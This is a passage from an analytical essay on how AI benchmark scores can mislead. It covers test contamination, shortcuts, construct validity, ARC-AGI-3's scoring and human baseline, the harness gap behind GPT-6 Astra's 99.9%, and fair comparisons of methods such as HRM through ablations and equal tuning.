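The best evidence that a milestone shows partial progress would come from finding that systems which pass it then do better at work it did not include. Few people have checked this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. The index may still be useful, since higher-ranked models may have come closer to the standard than lower-ranked ones, but a high rank was not enough to predict that a model could do the job.

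## What a test score reflects besides ability

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test tasks may also have appeared in the model's training data, or may not require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the people who set the human standard may not be typical.

### Contamination

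Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a system's training data, often happens by accident. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, translate them and discuss the answers. A developer can search the training text for exact copies and delete them, but this misses paraphrases.

Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the scores, for example by writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether models do worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They checked that the new problems resembled the old ones in how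 often people solved them, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were, so a lower score was unlikely to mean that the new problems were harder. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the best models of the time lost very little. Models that assigned higher probability to the original wording tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation.

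ExploitBench, a more recent example, shows why this matching matters. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because a model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drops can't be attributed entirely to contamination. The new version is still useful for comparing the two models, and Astra still scores well above Sol on it.

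Testers can also compare scores on public tasks with scores on held-out ones. ARC Prize does this for outside submissions that it verifies, and accepts a new score only if the two results differ by no more than 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The tolerance depends on how well the two sets match in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public games as intentionally easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games, which are held out and used to test commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness. The higher public score could be a sign of exposure to the public games, or those games could be easier, as the technical report states.

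### Shortcuts

A system takes a shortcut when it gets the right answers by a method that works on the test but fails elsewhere. It can do this without having seen the test tasks. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for shortcuts by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and, in one version, adding an irrelevant sentence. A problem about counting kiwis, for example, mentioned that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% on problems of this kind, which suggests that the models had learned to use every number they were given. The finding is weak evidence about current models because it comes from models of 2024, but the method is still just as useful for detecting shortcuts.

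Held-out tasks protect less against shortcuts than against memorisation. The ARC-AGI-3 report explains how a developer could prepare a model for the earlier ARC puzzles without seeing any of the private ones. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles of the same type, has it solve them, checks the solutions by computer and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough that any private puzzle will closely resemble several in the training data. ARC Prize believes that this happened with both earlier versions, intentionally or not. Its direct evidence is thin. Gemini 3 Deep Think knew ARC's colour code, but that shows only familiarity with the format, which a model could also pick up from reading about the puzzles.

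ARC Prize demonstrated the simplest shortcut for ARC-AGI-3 by publishing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games. The program replays moves that people had recorded, so it would fail on any other game. For this reason, ARC Prize never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, and says that testing on them is "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI".

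### Construct validity

Even a fairly obtained score on new tasks may not measure the ability the benchmark is named for. If it doesn't, the benchmark lacks construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in tests of language models. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and recorded how each benchmark's developers defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

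Most developers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of the definitions as contested. A benchmark for "reasoning" or "harmlessness" may therefore measure something that other researchers would call by another name. About 27% of the benchmarks used tasks chosen partly because they were easy to get. For example, students sit some mathematics competitions without calculators, so the organisers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on those problems and still make mistakes with larger numbers, which the test would not reveal.

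Scoring rules can also distort test results. If a logic test requires answers in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. The reviewers recommend that developers separate the ability they want to measure from other skills the task requires.

Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. Suppose two models score 72% and 70% on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, which measures how much it would vary by chance with a different sample of tasks, is about 4.5 percentage points. The two-point lead is therefore almost no evidence that the first model is better. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.45 points, and the same lead would be convincing.

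A valid test of one ability can still lead people to a wrong conclusion about another. A model that passes a multiple-choice medical exam has a lot of medical knowledge, but passing isn't enough to show that it can treat patients. This problem especially affects claims about AGI, because every benchmark tests only a small part of what people can do.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of an agent

ARC-AGI-3 is based on a clearer definition than most benchmarks are. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designed the test to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The test consists of 135 small games: 25 public, 55 semi-private, and 55 for ARC Prize's competition.

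The player, human or machine, faces a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only covers how to reply. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to achieve it. Nothing on the grid changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

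Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help little. They also tried to prevent wins by luck, aiming for levels that a player pressing keys at random would beat no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They relaxed this target for the first level, which random play can beat about once in 355 attempts in one game.

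To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games had too much in common. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, that things which share structure have a short joint description.

These precautions make it hard to do well by recalling facts or guessing, but they do less to stop developers from building a system specifically for games of this type. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs without an internet connection. This is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, although on a different set of games. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

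### How action efficiency becomes a score

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs to finish each level on first meeting the game, and compares this with a human baseline. In the notation of *VISTA* (2026), which follows the official scorer, the score for a finished level is

$$S_{\ell} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_{\ell}}{a_{\ell}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where h is the human baseline for level ℓ and a is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio penalises slow play heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The maximum of 1.15 keeps one lucky discovery from dominating the result. (The equation in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text agrees with the scorer.)

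The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the hardest levels count most. A further rule, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limits the game score to the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. An invented game with six levels shows how the parts fit together:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
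|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the weighted scores to 9.75, so the agent scores 46% on the game. It could not have scored more than 15/21, or 71%, without finishing the last level. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

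A total score can be hard to interpret because it combines how many levels an agent finishes with how efficiently it finishes them. An agent would score 50% if it finished every level with 41% more actions than the baseline, but also if it played half of the games perfectly and finished no levels in the rest. The first agent learns every game a little slowly, while the second lacks some important ability.

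The action count includes only moves in the game, not thinking time or a system's internal tool calls. ARC Prize chose this measure because it shows how much experience a player needed and penalises trying everything. But it ignores computation, as does Chollet's formula for intelligence. To save money, the testers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the results, since a model that needed more actions than that would earn at most 4% for the level.

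### One model, two harnesses

The best commercial model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the semi-private games, with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before each reply.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It discards the model's private reasoning after each action but keeps the visible reply, so the model can write itself notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form the testers can't read, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

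| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

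With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The harness therefore made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting. Even at "none", the model can reason in its visible replies. This may also explain why "none" scored twice as high as "low" in the Standard harness. The model keeps the conclusions in its replies for the next turn but loses those it reaches in private reasoning.

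ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little. The 99.9% is the best of six results whose average is 98.3%. The run at maximum effort scored 98.6%, and in that run Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's headline score and its claim of human parity therefore come from different runs, though this makes no practical difference here.

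The higher-scoring runs also cost less. Astra's best standard run cost an average of about $475 per game across 55 games, and its best adapter run cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for when people use their models) and was 3.7 times as fast.

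A leading model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models took the test under different conditions. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, which OpenAI disclosed in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison spread, including to TNW's own coverage, which left out the caveat.

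The known results make it easy to see where the gap comes from:

| Model and games | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Of the 92.1-point increase from 7.8% to 99.9%, 54.9 points come from replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness. Only the first part is evidence that Astra is better than Sol, because comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% keeps the games, the scoring rule and the harness the same. That improvement is still very large, and TNW's headline is overstated, since by this count the new model contributed more of the increase than the harness did.

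Comparing Астra and Sol within OpenAI's adapter would be just as fair, but Sol's score on the semi-private games with that adapter is missing. On the public games, OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22%, and Astra's lead would be larger in points than it is in the Standard harness. This is only a rough guess, because a harness's effect can vary between sets of games.

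### The case for testing a model as people use it

OpenAI had raised the question of the harness before Astra came out, in its July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The post begins with Sol's score of only 7.8% on simple grid games, which was puzzling because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

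OpenAI's researchers examined Sol's attempts and found that the harness was making the model forget. It deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 40 grids. Some levels take longer than that, so Sol could lose the record of how a level began.

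The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because customers do, and that people learn little about what a model can do for them from a score produced with a harness nobody would use in practice.

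OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A person who forgot every thought after each key press would also do badly at these games, but that wouldn't mean they were slow to learn. The settings contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use them.

### The case for one neutral interface

ARC Prize wants its leaderboard to show what a model can do with a task that nobody prepared it for. Engineers who know the games can write strategies into a harness, and the score then partly measures the engineers' intelligence. The foundation thinks a model should be tested like a person who walks into a testing centre with no idea what the test will be.

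To support this, the technical report describes an experiment with harnesses that hired researchers had built around three of the public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model use code to search its own history of moves. The testers then tried the harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had worked on neither game, so the Duke harness helped on one new game but not the other. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, but the experiment is better evidence that they carry over unpredictably than that they don't carry over at all.

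The evidence concerns harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's settings were not built for it. François Chollet accepted this distinction. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" while allowing general settings available to every customer. He conceded that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model it tests this way.

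The Standard harness still has the advantage of treating every company alike. Scores from adapters compare one company's model and memory software with another's, and an outsider can't tell whether the model or the software made the difference. The games also remain possible with the Standard harness, since the model can choose to write down what it has learned. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with those notes.

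Writing good notes, however, is a skill of its own. Human testers had no notepad but didn't need one, because they could remember what they had been thinking. A low score in the Standard harness might therefore mean that a model learns slowly or that it takes poor notes. Astra scored almost 100% as soon as it could keep its reasoning and its history, which suggests that notes were a large part of its trouble. A run with only one of OpenAI's two settings turned on would help show which kind of memory mattered.

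The gap has persisted in newer models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. It used an adapter, and according to Faisal it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored almost as high with an adapter, at 97.5%, but 49.8% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. The adapter results are more useful for choosing a model to buy for long tasks, and the standard results for judging how much a model can do with little help.

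### Who the human baseline describes

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching the human baseline, so its meaning depends on how ARC Prize built that baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public (486 according to the technical report, 458 according to the later data release) at a centre in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants were paid $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game. None had played it before, and they had 20 to 30 minutes for it. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

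ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. People who did not finish the level do not affect the baseline.

Suppose ten people try a game with a single level, and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is the third-best result, 40 actions. The first three people score 100%, the fourth scores (40/60)², or 44%, and the six who don't finish score zero. The average score is 34%, although matching the baseline scores 100% by definition.

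Real data show the same effect. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and solved each public game. Across these games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. This is consistent with the 42% success rate because people who fail a game still get some credit for the levels they finish.

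The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true only in the sense that at least two people solved each game. Nobody solved all of them, and the typical tester failed more games than they solved. momom2, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, accuses ARC Prize of choosing its measures so that people are sure to score well, and objects that the limits on the score hide performance above the human level.

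There are reasons to ignore the people who gave up. The test is meant to show how efficiently people learn a game, and someone who never learned it has no action count to compare. The finishers were also not an elite group. Chollet, signing as Francois on Hacker News, pointed out that many testers were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often use people with doctorates as their standard.

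The low average also reflects more than ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before the time limit, so many people probably stopped because they were bored or wanted to try an easier game for the $5. ARC Prize excluded the clearest cases, but a model doesn't quit out of boredom, and this partly helps it in a comparison with the average tester. An average person with good reason to try could probably do better than 48% at these games.

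The appropriate human baseline depends on the claim. Astra's 99.9% supports the claim that it learns these games at least as efficiently as a typical person who manages to learn them. A comparison with people in general would use the average tester's score, which a system might match with a much lower score than Astra's. Sol's 38.3% on the public games is far below the 100% baseline but only ten points below the average that OpenAI estimated for people on the same games.

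The small number of testers adds some uncertainty. In the game sp80, only two people reached the end, so the slower one set the baseline for the last level, which carries 29% of the game's weight. Another ten testers might have produced quite a different baseline. Chance differences between testers matter less for the total, which averages over many games, but they can distort the result for a single game.

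The baseline has also changed. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level and capped level scores at 100%. It switched to the median because a single lucky choice could decide the second-best result. It raised the cap to 115% because a player who beat the baseline on every other level could still score below 100% overall after one weak level. In the ten-person example above, the old baseline would have been 30 actions. An agent that needed 40 would have scored 56% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize puts the overall effect at only half a percentage point, but the leading models scored below 1% at the time and had little to gain. As *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes, the foundation also published new versions of fifteen public games on the same day, 14 April 2026. Scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable, because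 they may differ due to the games, the baseline or the system.

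## Comparing candidate methods on equal terms

When a laboratory announces that a new method beats an old one, the two systems usually differ in more than the method. One may have had more training data, computing power or tuning, and any of these could explain a higher score. To compare methods fairly, researchers choose a strong existing system as the baseline and give both the same data, size, computing power and tuning effort. They repeat the runs and report how much the results vary. They then remove parts of the new method one at a time to see which matter, and check whether the advantage holds in larger models.

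The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of June 2025 is a good example of these steps because its developers published their code and other researchers then did much of the checking. The main analysis is ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

### The claim for HRM

Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, built HRM with only 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas large language models have billions. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of about 41% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the paper's text gives 40.3%), ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%. The paper presented the result as an advance toward "general-purpose reasoning systems", and posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

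HRM's design is inspired by the brain. A slow module is meant to plan and a fast one to work out the details, with two fast updates for each slow one. An outer loop runs both modules repeatedly. After each pass, HRM produces a complete answer, then either stops or starts another pass from its current internal state. During training, the network gets feedback after every pass.

HRM has an unusual training method, which turns each example pair into a separate exercise marked with a label for the puzzle it came from. At test time, HRM receives only the test grid and the label. The developers also created up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. HRM answered the variants of each test grid, and its two most common answers became its two permitted attempts.

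### Choosing a baseline and matching it

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) of the same size, trained on the same data. HRM scored more than twice as high. But the transformer lacked both HRM's two modules and its outer loop, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the gain. A transformer with the loop would have been a stronger baseline.

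The comparison with o3-mini-high is harder still to interpret. HRM had trained on the examples from the same 400 puzzles it was tested on, while the language model saw a puzzle's examples only in its prompt. The language model was also scored on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, and HRM on public ones. The scores show that a small specialised network did about as well on these puzzles as a general model that nobody had prepared for them, but they don't show that one design reasons better than the other.

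Matching methods by parameter count is complicated because people count parameters differently. HRM stores a table with a learned list of numbers for every puzzle label. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, found that this table adds 449 million parameters to the 27 million in the network. HRM's simpler successor, the 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model, has a table of the same size. HRM is therefore about four times as large as its successor when counting only the networks, but 4% larger when the tables are included. The network-only counts are a fair measure of the compute needed to solve one puzzle, because HRM then looks up a single table entry, but they understate how much the system has stored.

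Two networks with the same number of parameters can also use very different amounts of computation. HRM applies the same layers repeatedly, so it uses more computation than an ordinary transformer of its size. Neri and colleagues compared the original HRM, which ran its fast module's layers twice per cycle, with a modified version that had the same number of parameters but ran those layers twelve times per cycle.

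Identical settings on paper do not always produce the same training. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this family to predict patterns in the Game of Life, a grid simulation with fixed rules. The network scored 63% on unfamiliar cases when it learned from 8,192 examples at once. It scored 38% when they split the same number into four smaller batches and added up the corrections, a common way to save memory. A laboratory whose chips have less memory could therefore follow the published settings and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

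Researchers can avoid some of these problems by retraining every baseline themselves. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they did so, and report ARC-AGI-1 scores of 40.3% for HRM, 44.6% for the Tiny Recursive Model and 59.5% for their own system. The first two scores match the originally published scores to the decimal. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce both exactly, so the comparison may mix results from different laboratories. If it does, their system's roughly 15-point lead over the Tiny Recursive Model would partly reflect different training conditions.

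### The gap between 41% and 32%

ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. The drop of 9 points could mean that HRM fits the public puzzles too closely, but it could also be chance. If a system has a probability p of solving each puzzle in a set of n, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 400 public puzzles this gives 2.5 points, and for the 100 hidden ones 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

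$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{400} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}} \approx 0.053$$

The difference is 9 points, or 1.7 times its standard error of about 5.3. If HRM were equally good on both sets, a gap of at least this size would appear about 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a drop of 19, so the results are compatible with no real drop and also with HRM being only about half as good on hidden puzzles.

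Most of the uncertainty comes from the small hidden set. If HRM had scored 32% on 400 hidden puzzles, the standard error of the 9-point drop would have been 3.4 points, and chance would have been an unlikely explanation. But ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, so even a statistically convincing drop might only mean that the hidden puzzles are harder. If they are easier, the 9 points understate the problem. ARC Prize considers the drop on the high side of normal variation, and argues that a badly overfitted system would have fallen to around 10% or less. Severe overfitting is therefore unlikely, but milder overfitting is still possible.

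The formula also covers only one kind of luck, the choice of puzzles. Training is another. A network starts from random numbers and sees its examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Neri and colleagues trained HRM and their modified version with two seeds each, and measured roughly what share of the cells in each answer was right:

| Version | First seed | Second seed |
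|---|---|---|
| Original HRM | 60.6% | 58.1% |
| Modified HRM | 60.3% | 42.4% |

With only the first seed, they would have reported a tie. With only the second, the modification would have looked like a serious mistake.

Repeated runs are useful only if researchers take their spread into account. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a basic and a stabilised version of their network with three seeds each. On one Game of Life test, the basic version averaged 61.95% with a standard deviation of 3.32 points, and the stabilised version averaged 66.08% with a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard error of the first average is 3.32/√3, or 1.9 points, so the improvement of 4.1 points is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be decent evidence from thirty runs, but it is weak evidence from three, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. With three runs, a standard test would require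 more than four standard errors. The evidence that the changes made training more stable is much stronger, since the standard deviation fell by a factor of 30.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained in *Less is More* that the HRM paper had no table of ablations. ARC Prize ran an ablation that replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.

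Jolicoeur-Martineau cites exact scores from that analysis. Together with ARC Prize's finding that the two networks perform equally well in a single pass, they separate the effect of the modules from that of the loop:

| Network | Single pass | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About 19% | 35.7% |
| HRM's two modules | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds about 17 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. HRM's two modules add nothing in a single pass and 3.3 points with the loop, and some of that gain may come from HRM's extra computation. The "more than a twofold" improvement over the original baseline was therefore real, but nearly all of it came from the loop, which the paper had emphasized much less than the brain-inspired hierarchy.

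ARC Prize then examined how the loop helps. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. On these puzzles, the loop mainly improves what the network learns in training. Extra passes at test time, which could let HRM work longer on hard puzzles and correct its mistakes, add much less. When both had to answer in a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

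Researchers can also remove part of a method's training data and measure how its score changes. HRM had trained on examples from 960 puzzles: the 400 evaluation puzzles, 400 public training puzzles and 160 from the related ConceptARC collection. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples of the 400 evaluation puzzles, it still reached 31%. About three quarters of the original score therefore did not depend on the other 560 puzzles.

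The result makes it unlikely that HRM had become generally good at puzzles and then applied that skill to new ones. It had mostly learned each puzzle from that puzzle's examples, through a long training run. Learning this way was not contamination, because the training data never included the answers to the test grids. ARC Prize's run on the 100 hidden puzzles took more than nine hours. ARC Prize did not have time for a stricter experiment, which would train a separate copy of HRM for each puzzle. It guessed that the score would be close to 21%, the result of an earlier system that works this way.

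### Why the effects of parts do not add up

The Tiny Recursive Model came with the table of ablations that HRM lacked. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two modules with one small network and changed several details of training. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau then undid the changes one at a time:

| Single change back toward HRM | Accuracy | Drop in points |
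|---|---|---|
| Train the stopping rule with an extra pass | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Use two networks instead of one | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| Stop averaging the parameters over time | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Use four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Use the transformer's attention mechanism | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Repeat the network fewer times per pass | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| Learn only from the last steps of a pass | 56.5% | 30.9 |

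The seven drops add up to 79 points, but the two models differ by only 32.4. The parts overlap, so once one is missing, removing another lowers the score less. Each figure is the effect of removing one part while keeping all the others, so the last row does not show that one change accounts for 31 of the 32 points.

An ablation result from one kind of task may also not hold for others. In this table, two networks do worse than one, despite having twice as many parameters. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate modules at equal parameter counts in their own system. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, but worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Across the studies, there is good evidence that HRM doesn't need its hierarchy, but not that the hierarchy does harm.

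### What the Tiny Recursive Model relies on

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of ablation. They took a copy of the model ARC Prize had used for verification and changed the test-time procedure without retraining the model.

The model's first choice was right for 40.00% of the 400 public puzzles when it came from a vote among answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle. The model got 29.25% right with one attempt at the original puzzle and no vote. Voting added 10.75 points, or 43 puzzles. Other systems can use voting too, so a fair comparison would allow it for both sides or neither, and count the computing it takes.

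This difference is more reliable than the gap between HRM's two scores because both versions were tested on the same puzzles. It depends only on the puzzles that one version solved and the other did not. If voting fixed 53 answers and spoiled 10, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, compared with 3.3 points if the versions had been tested on separate sets of 400. Anyone can make this more precise comparison when researchers publish results for each puzzle.

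Next, Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced each puzzle's label with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The network doesn't see the examples at test time, so the label is its only access to a puzzle's rule. A person who got only the test grid would also fail. This result shows that the model needs the right label, but it gives little evidence about how much the label table and the network each contribute.

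The model is seriously limited in that it can attempt only puzzles whose labels appeared in its training, so every new puzzle requires more training. Someone who defines general intelligence as efficient learning should count that training among the resources used to solve the puzzle.

The researchers also decoded the model's answer after each of its four recursion steps. It was right on 38.25% of puzzles after the first step and 40.50% after the last, so the later steps added little accuracy at test time. This fits ARC Prize's finding about HRM. All of these results come from one trained copy, as Roye-Azar and colleagues point out, and a different version might use its later steps more.

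### Gains that shrink under equal tuning

Tuning is the hardest thing to match, because developers know their own method well and have more reason to find good settings for it than for a rival. In the study by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, the final system scored 71% on arithmetic problems with unfamiliar values, and the best earlier model scored 36%. The researchers had tried eight ways of sending corrections back through the loop and used the best one in the final system. With another of the eight, the system scored 18%. This choice alone changed the score by 53 points, more than the 35-point lead over the best earlier model. The earlier models had kept their original training recipes.

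Research on optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training, has measured the problem most directly. Most developers use AdamW, but many papers have claimed that a newer optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives and found that a widely copied recipe for AdamW used a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how large each adjustment is. Correcting it made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so a new optimiser could look twice as fast as the poorly tuned AdamW without being any better than the corrected version.

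To tune every optimiser equally, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. They did the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data, and a shorter one for six more. Giving every optimiser identical settings would have been easier but unfair, because the best values can differ widely. Weight decay, for example, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for its rival Lion.

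After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved results on practical benchmarks. The ranking also depended on when the optimisers were compared, because those that led early in training sometimes fell behind by the end.

### Gains that depend on scale

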